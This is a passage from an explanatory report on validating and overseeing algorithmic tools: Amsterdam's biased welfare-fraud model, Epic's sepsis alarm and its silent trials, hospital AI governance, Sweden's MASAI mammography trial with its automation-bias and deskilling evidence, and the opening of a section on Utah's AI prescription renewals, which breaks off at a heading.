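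The criteria still left room for disagreement, because choosing a measure of bias does not settle how large a gap is acceptable. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 5,000 to 6,000 applications, probably enough to distinguish a 22% gap from chance, but more people would have been investigated needlessly. The city could have avoided most of that harm by letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate while it recorded the model's scores, or by starting with a small share of applicants, much as Utah later released its AI prescription renewals in stages.

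### Was it ever a suitable task?

One interpretation is that the safeguards worked. The city tested an idea, found that it didn't work as hoped and stopped before it could harm many people. The silent trial revealed one bias. The live pilot showed signs of another, and also showed that the model no longer outperformed caseworkers, which the earlier tests hadn't revealed.

De Zwart thinks the city should never have considered the task. He questions whether a government may use data on people's past behavior to judge what they will do, and regards the careful testing as effort spent on "fundamentally a bad idea". In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor, researcher Hilde Weerts says one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If she is right, a live test of such a model can reveal discrimination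 only after some applicants have suffered it. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, objected that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person.

Some people who worked on or studied such systems drew nearly the opposite lesson. Loek Berkers, one of the model's data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated, and said the council had always told the city so.

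Berkers and Chen are right that the caseworkers' bias needed attention, but even if Amsterdam had held the caseworkers and Smart Check to the same standard, it would have had no reason to switch to the model. In the pilot, the model's errors were biased in the same direction as the caseworkers', its flags were about as reliable as theirs, and it selected more people.

It is less clear whether a better model would have been acceptable. At the Participation Council's figure of 3%, 1,600 applications would contain only about 48 fraudulent ones, though perhaps more with honest mistakes, which limits what any model could achieve. The task also does poorly on the criteria that most organizations use. A wrongful investigation can do serious harm, and nobody can undo an unannounced home visit. Beyond a first look at the file, caseworkers can check a flag only by investigating the applicant, which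 is the harm the city wanted to reduce. Bara's matrix would have ruled out AI here, because the consequences were serious and the model had no record on live cases. But the city learned how its caseworkers were performing only because it had tried to build a model, though it could have measured their performance without one.

### After Smart Check

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said it had no plans to use AI to evaluate welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

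In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Amsterdam's city government conceded that it could not eliminate bias, since everyone has some. It said that a second person checks every decision on an application, and it planned a new pilot in which investigators would check some people at random as well as those who aroused suspicion. This is a better way to measure bias than anything in the Smart Check project, because past investigations reveal errors only among people already under suspicion, while random checks show how common errors are in each group. Random checks would still burden people who had done nothing to attract suspicion, so the city would need to keep the checks brief.

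The city also made enforcement milder. It planned lower fines, and Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) limited the definition of a breach of the duty to provide information to deliberate attempts to misuse benefits. This may help people who make honest mistakes more than a better model would have, because it reduces the harm they face when a mistake is found.

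Amsterdam did not give up on algorithms in general. The month before Groot Wassink ended the project, the city told the local audit office that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025, it has used one to select qualifying tax relief requests from residents with low incomes and little savings, with a member of staff making the final decision (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*). De Zwart had suggested something similar when he asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. The tax relief tool can still hurt people if staff accept its mistakes and refuse relief to someone who qualifies, but it doesn't lead to investigators visiting anyone's home.

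## Hospitals testing a sepsis alarm on their own patients

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, but hospitals usually buy their predictive tools. In 2024, 80% of the US hospitals that used such tools got at least some of them from their electronic health records supplier, according to ASTP/ONC's government survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. US regulators have long expected banks to validate a vendor's model for their own use. Hospitals have as good a reason to do this, because a model that works on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. The best-documented example is a sepsis alarm sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of health records software.

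Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs. It is hard to recognize early, and deaths rise by about 4% with each hour's delay in treatment, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic's model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using information such as vital signs and laboratory results. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider sepsis.

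The hospital delegates constant monitoring of patients to the model and leaves diagnosis and treatment to people. A nurse can check an alarm by examining the patient. But if the model misses a case of sepsis, the patient's score stays low and no alarm prompts the nurse to check.

### The Michigan test

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

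Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

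They set the alarm to go off at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis, and that the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. For 1,000 patients, those rates work out roughly as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
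| Flagged | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A random sample of 180 of these patients would include about 13 with sepsis, so the alarm found only about ten more than chance would.

Epic's figures were higher partly because it defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's first version also used antibiotics as an input. A patient already on antibiotics for suspected sepsis is easy to score correctly, but by then the alarm comes too late to help. The Michigan researchers therefore left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Kamran and colleagues,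 cited by Dutta and colleagues, later found that the original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment began.

Michigan was not an unusually bad site for the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

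### Epic's reply

Epic answered that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. Epic also calculated that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

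The point about the threshold is only partly right. A higher threshold would have reduced the 157 false alarms, but the model would also have caught fewer than the 23 of 70 septic patients it did catch. The low AUROC indicates that the model ranks patients poorly by risk, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The point about tuning is correct, but it supports what the Michigan researchers did, since a hospital can't tune an alarm without testing it on its own patients.

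The best argument for Epic's alarm is that it flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might have missed. They amount to about five in every 1,000 stays, or one for every 38 patients flagged. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each flagged patient, the hospital spends a little over three hours to find one such case, which seems reasonable for a disease this deadly. The full burden would be greater, because some flagged patients would get tests and antibiotics they didn't need, and because staff who have checked 30 patients without sepsis may not check the next one properly.

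Hospitals kept using the original model after the poor results. Michigan's own hospital used it for live alerts until switching to a new version in late 2024, and more than 100 health care organizations still used it in August 2025, according to an Epic count reported by Wong and colleagues. Michigan may have changed the threshold or the way staff responded after 2021. Still, a hospital can measure a tool's weaknesses precisely and keep using it for years, especially if it has no better alarm.

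### The redesigned alarm

Epic released the second version of its sepsis alarm in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had trained the new one this way. The new version did better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

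To compare the sites, the researchers set the new alarm's threshold at each one so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. These approximate counts per 1,000 visits are based on their rates.

| Health system | Threshold | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
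| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more than 16 cases. Neither hospital could have worked out the right threshold from Epic's own tests.

The table also makes the alarm look more effective than it was. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count has come back, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. If they are included, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there in time, not 60%.

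Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, held a silent trial before deciding whether to use the new version. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits and then ran it on 198,494 new ones in nine hospitals between March and August 2024. The computer stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other common definitions.

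But in 68% of those visits, the emergency department treated the patients and sent them home, and very few of them had sepsis. A model can raise its overall AUROC by giving low scores to people with minor problems such as sprained ankles. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75, and the threshold with the best balance of hits and false alarms would have flagged 36% of them. A committee that saw only the 0.89 would have expected the alarm to be much more useful on the wards.

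An alarm's measured accuracy also depends on how analysts count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the new version was running silently without local training. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to the experience of a nurse, who has to respond to each alert without knowing how the patient's stay will end.

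### From intake to retirement

Many hospitals now have a committee that decides whether to adopt such tools. At Duke Health in North Carolina, staff must register any algorithm that may affect patient care, whether it uses machine learning or a simple formula that clinicians have agreed on, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. A vice dean for data science and a chief quality officer co-chair Duke's oversight committee, whose members include nursing leaders (Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*).

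Stanford Health Care in California first decides which tools need a full assessment. A tool that transcribes Zoom meetings, for example, does not need one, a Stanford official explains in *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, published by Becker's Hospital Review. For the rest, Stanford examines how useful the tool would be, its ethical effects and how much monitoring it would need. The ethics team starts with an interview about how the tool works and where it fits into clinical work, and aims to finish within 30 days. Stanford HEAL-AI, which runs these reviews, sometimes helps the hospital refuse a tool because the risks are too great or the benefits too small. A governance group that includes executives makes the final decision.

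Duke's sequence includes a silent evaluation on live data, which *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes as the phase after development. A hypothetical hospital that combined the two systems' methods might handle a sepsis alarm like this:

1. Intake: the head of emergency medicine registers the alarm, takes responsibility for it and describes what staff will do when it goes off.
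2. Risk tier: the committee puts it in the highest tier because a missed case can kill, even though a doctor decides on treatment.
3. Silent trial: the model scores every patient for three months. Analysts compare the scores with later diagnoses, separately for each type of ward and group of patients, and choose a threshold.
4. Limited release: one emergency department starts using the alarm. The committee measures how quickly nurses respond and whether septic patients get antibiotics sooner.
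5. Monitoring: analysts count caught cases, missed cases and false alarms every month and compare them with limits that the committee set in advance.
6. Retirement: if the alarm exceeds a limit, the committee retrains it or switches it off, and warns staff who have come to rely on it.

The last two steps are probably the weakest in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, change and retire their models. Another review, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), reports that 84% of published frameworks for introducing AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. It also found that standards often don't specify how often to review a model or how bad its results must be before a hospital acts. A committee that hasn't set a limit before release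 can easily let a failing alarm run for another few months.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The guidance is voluntary and, according to the National Law Review, was the first formal framework on AI from a US accrediting body. Its seven elements include governance, privacy, data security, ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems (Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). It also recommends local validation (ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*).

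According to Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety problems, so it covers an alarm that gradually gets worse. A hospital would still need to notice the decline before reporting it, and a septic patient whom the alarm never flagged looks much like any other late diagnosis.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that follow these practices, and CHAI released detailed playbooks to help them prepare. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the program certifies an organization's governance, not individual AI products or uses. This is sensible because the same sepsis model performed so differently at four health systems that a hospital would have learned little from a national certificate for the product. But patients may assume that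 a certified hospital has accurate tools. The Joint Commission could make the certificate more informative by asking hospitals to publish how many cases each important alarm detects and misses.

### Which hospitals test their tools

In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to the latest national survey, which ASTP/ONC published in September 2025. Of these, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data or their health system's, and 74% had tested for bias. Only 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias, though both shares had risen since 2023.

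For accuracy, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested, and about 3% reported no testing at all. For bias, 21% didn't know. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health technology, so a "don't know" suggests that any results had not reached the people running the system.

Small and independent hospitals test less. The breakdown by type of hospital appears to count those that tested all or most of their models.

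| Type of hospital | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI (37%, against 86% of hospitals in a system), so the gap affects fewer patients than the table suggests. The figures for system members may be too high, because a small rural hospital could truthfully report a test that its parent organization ran mostly on patients at a big-city medical center, where the right threshold might be quite different.

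Hospitals also test administrative tools less often than clinical ones. Researchers who analyzed the 2023 survey thought hospitals might wrongly consider administrative tools less risky, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This gap in testing has become more important since then, because the share of AI-using hospitals that apply AI to billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

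The survey doesn't cover how good the tests were or what hospitals did with the results. Michigan could have answered "yes" for the original sepsis model throughout the years it kept using that model.

### What a silent trial misses

Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on silent trials, wants them to become mandatory for medical AI (University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*). Silent trials are the best way to measure a model's accuracy, because an alarm that clinicians can see changes the evidence used to judge it. The four-system study counts a patient as septic only if a clinician ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, a false alarm can be recorded as correct. A correct alarm can also be recorded as false if early treatment prevents the organ damage that would have confirmed it.

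Wong and colleagues acknowledged that staff's reactions might have inflated their results. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They could not test both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care, so a hospital has its best chance of keeping staff's reactions out of the results if it tests before switching on its first alarm.

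A hospital can use a silent trial to count the alarms, but not to learn how staff will respond or how soon nurses would start to dismiss them, because staff never see the alarms. With 24 false alerts for every true one, a nurse who ignored them all would be right 96% of the time. The hospital has to measure staff response after release, for example by recording how long staff take to reach a flagged patient and whether that time grows from month to month.

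Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to prevent alarm fatigue, and Wong and colleagues also recommend this. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute at Tufts, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. The simulation may exaggerate the harm, because a nurse who has seen one alert may watch that patient more closely. But a hospital that plans to mute alerts should apply the same rule to the stored scores from its silent trial, so that it tests the alarm it will actually use.

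Silent trials are also too short to detect most drift. The Mass General Brigham model stayed equally accurate for five and a half months, but patients, equipment and record-keeping change over years. Even a change unrelated to AI can cause drift. For example, if a hospital's laboratory started taking longer to return blood counts, more patients would become septic before the new Epic model could give them a reliable score.

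There is an ethical objection to keeping the scores hidden. At the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, the Mass General Brigham model would have flagged about 4,800 visits by patients with sepsis, and nobody told their doctors. But it would also have flagged about 37,000 visits by patients without sepsis, some of whom might have received unnecessary antibiotics, and nobody knew whether the alarm would do more good than harm. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has linked Epic's model to better outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts, but staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. A hospital could get a more reliable answer by introducing the alarm in randomly chosen wards first and comparing deaths there with deaths in the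 other wards, as Swedish researchers did when they randomly assigned women to two ways of reading breast scans.

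## Breast screening in Sweden and the number of readers per scan

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system scored each scan first, and most scans then went to only one radiologist. Most organizations rely on judgment to decide how much human checking an AI system needs, but these researchers measured what happened to patients when radiologists did less of it.

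European guidelines recommend two readers because one radiologist may miss a cancer that another sees. But the second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the trial's first report, cites an estimate of 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 scans read a second time. Many countries also lack the staff for a second reading. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

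### How the AI assigned readers

Women in both groups had the same kind of appointment. After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's computer system randomly assigned each woman to a group. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, and the second could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that part of Sweden.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start but first looked at the images without marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they then looked at them with the program's marks on suspicious areas. The program also flagged the riskiest 1% of scans. A radiologist always made the final decision, but the researchers told radiologists to recall the women with flagged scans for more tests unless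 the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The score works like a risk tier, except that the AI assigns it separately to each scan. If the AI gives a low score to a scan with cancer, that scan gets less of the checking that might catch the mistake.

The researchers took several precautions. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read, so the best readers couldn't all choose the same group. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could stop the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only three cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual five.

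### Three rounds of results

The results came out in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

| Published | Measure | AI group | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first 80,020 women | Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| | Scan readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| 2025, all 105,915 women | Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| | Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| | Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
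| 2026, after two more years | Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| | Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| | Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In 2023, the AI group easily passed the safety check. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The researchers did not time the readings, but they estimated that at 50 scans an hour the saving would equal 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

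Among all the women, screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, a difference too large to put down to chance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists also found 23 more "in situ" cancers in the AI group, which are cancers that have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of these never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to needless treatment. About half of the increase was in high-grade cases, which is somewhat reassuring.

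### Why the last result took years

The main measure in MASAI was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman is cleared at one screening and before the next. The number of cancers found at screening is less informative because it leaves out those that radiologists missed and can rise when they find more harmless ones. Some interval cancers grow after the scan, but when researchers look back at the earlier images, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so their number is the closest measure of the harm from missed cases.

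They are also rare. Fewer than two in 1,000 women in the trial had one, so the researchers needed about 100,000 participants and then had to follow the last of them for two years. The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether the AI group was "non-inferior", which they had defined in advance as having no more than 20% more interval cancers, a limit they accepted in return for less reading. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a benefit of the AI, but a difference of 11 cancers could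 easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. But doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group, at screening or in the following two years, and only 355 in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer in that group over the next two years.

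Chance may explain some of the remaining 65 cancers. The rest would presumably have shown up at a later screening, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier helps the patient, but finding a harmless one raises the sensitivity figure just as much. If the benefit is real, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening. The researchers want to study this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

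### When the AI misleads the radiologist

While MASAI was still running, another experiment had much more worrying findings. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results.

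| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The danger is probably smaller in a clinic than in the experiment, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient's health depended on the answers.

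*Automation bias in action*, a newer study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British screening program as they read scans with an AI system's prompts. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at the suspicious area less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they coped much better with false alarms. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that cancers the AI misses are more dangerous than its false alarms.

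Lång and colleagues argued in the first MASAI report that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate had stayed the same. But a radiologist who trusts the AI too much may overlook a cancer it failed to mark, which doesn't add a false positive. The interval cancer result is better evidence, because it would eventually include those missed cancers.

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct AI finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where the AI was the first reader and a person the second, the human readers missed cancer 45 times. In 13 of those cases, the reader had dismissed a correct flag from the AI.

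### Why both results can be true

MASAI measured the combined effect of the AI's help and its mistakes, while the experiments specifically tested how people respond to the mistakes. A combined result can hide a large weakness, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 90 of the cancers. Without AI, a radiologist would find 71% of both the marked and the unmarked cancers. If using AI lowers detection to 39% for the ten unmarked cancers, the radiologist misses about three more of them. Finding 67 of the 90 marked cancers instead of 64 makes up for this.

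If the AI missed 30 of the 100 cancers, the radiologist would lose nearly ten and would have to find about 59 of the 70 marked ones instead of 50. The same human weakness could therefore be tolerable with one AI system but dangerous with another.

The trial's procedure probably helped too. Radiologists looked at each scan before seeing any marks, and two of them read the riskiest scans. The AI also gathered most of the cancers into one list. About one in 14 scans that scored 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, so readers of that list had reason to stay alert. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting radiologists who knew the score to miss fewer cancers among high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk ones.

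The arrangement is worst for a woman whose cancer gets a low score. Only one radiologist reads her scan, knowing that the AI rated it low-risk and that cancer is extremely rare in that list. If the AI helps enough other women, the average result can be good even when many cancers like hers are missed. A clinic could measure the problem by mixing old low-scoring scans of known cancers into the single-reader list.

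Screening programs can also hide the AI's result from the radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a scan went to a joint discussion if the AI's score was above a set limit, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This protects the radiologists' independence but gives up most of the saving in work, since two people still read every scan.

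### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Radiologists can catch the AI's mistakes only if they can still read a scan well without it. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose such a skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

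Doctors who get used to the marks may search less carefully when there are none. But as Sánchez notes, the study was not randomized, and the patients or the season could also have affected the results. For example, if patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period were at lower risk, doctors would have found fewer growths even if their skill had not declined.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, and saw no lasting loss of skill.

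| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial could also have missed a small loss, especially among inexperienced doctors, who did fewer procedures in the last phase and may have been improving with practice.

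Neither study was about mammography, but a similar loss of skill could have distorted MASAI's results. The same radiologists read scans for both groups, so if using AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the AI would have looked better by comparison. There is little sign of this, since they found about five cancers per 1,000 women without AI, which was the program's usual rate before the trial.

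After full adoption, radiologists would no longer spend about half of their sessions reading without AI. Lång and colleagues also warned that evidence that AI is safe could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. Sánchez proposes regularly checking how well doctors perform without AI, but nobody yet knows how often clinics would need to do this.

### Where programs have adopted AI

Many Swedish regions and some programs elsewhere in Europe have started using AI in breast screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In the same source, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said there was "a rather low bar to get started", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. She has also said that programs should use only tested tools and monitor them continuously.

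*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the reading workload fell by a third. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's program requires two radiologists to read each scan independently. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither result comes from a randomized trial, so differences between the women or the readers may account for part of the improvement.

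British tests suggest that hospitals should require more than a working software connection before relying on the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a silent trial of Google's system at 12 sites. The live data differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to reset the threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a coding error in Aberdeen kept the scans of 4,992 women from reaching a different AI system, and that the system couldn't read another 1,260 because they fell outside its limits. A hospital that had already cut its radiologists' hours to match MASAI's savings would have had trouble getting those scans read.

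The MASAI results are a reason for local testing. Transpara's developers had calibrated its scale to give about a tenth of scans each score, but only 7% of the scans in the 2023 analysis scored 10. The share could be higher or lower elsewhere, which would change both the workload and the number of cancers on scans that only one person reads. The trial also used a single type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at one reading center, and it didn't record race or ethnicity.

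The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists found at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update would probably send more cancers to two readers, but it doesn't seem to help with the cancers that radiologists miss. The MASAI team is keeping its images for testing new versions. These tests can show whether the scores change, but not how radiologists would react.

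### Could low-risk scans go unread?

The 2023 results make it tempting to remove the radiologist from low-risk scans altogether.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

If nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers. Some women would also have avoided a needless recall. A health service short of radiologists might find more cancers by using the time saved elsewhere.

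At least one radiologist read every woman's scan in MASAI, so the trial can't show what would happen without one. Radiologists also acted on symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Those symptoms were the reason for recalling 114 of the 440 recalled women with scores of 1 to 9, so a program without a reader would need another way to act on them. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final results, said they do not support replacing radiologists with AI. A program would need a new randomized trial before leaving low-risk scans unread, with another wait of at least two years for the interval cancers.

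## Utah's staged trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a trial that could eventually let an AI system make a medical decision without a doctor reviewing it first. The system, made by Doctronic, decides whether patients may renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, doctors would check renewals only afterwards, and then only a sample. Utah originally planned to make its first reduction in human checking after 250 patients, while the Swedish breast screening trial followed more than 100,000 women to test a smaller reduction.

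### How the state set its rules aside

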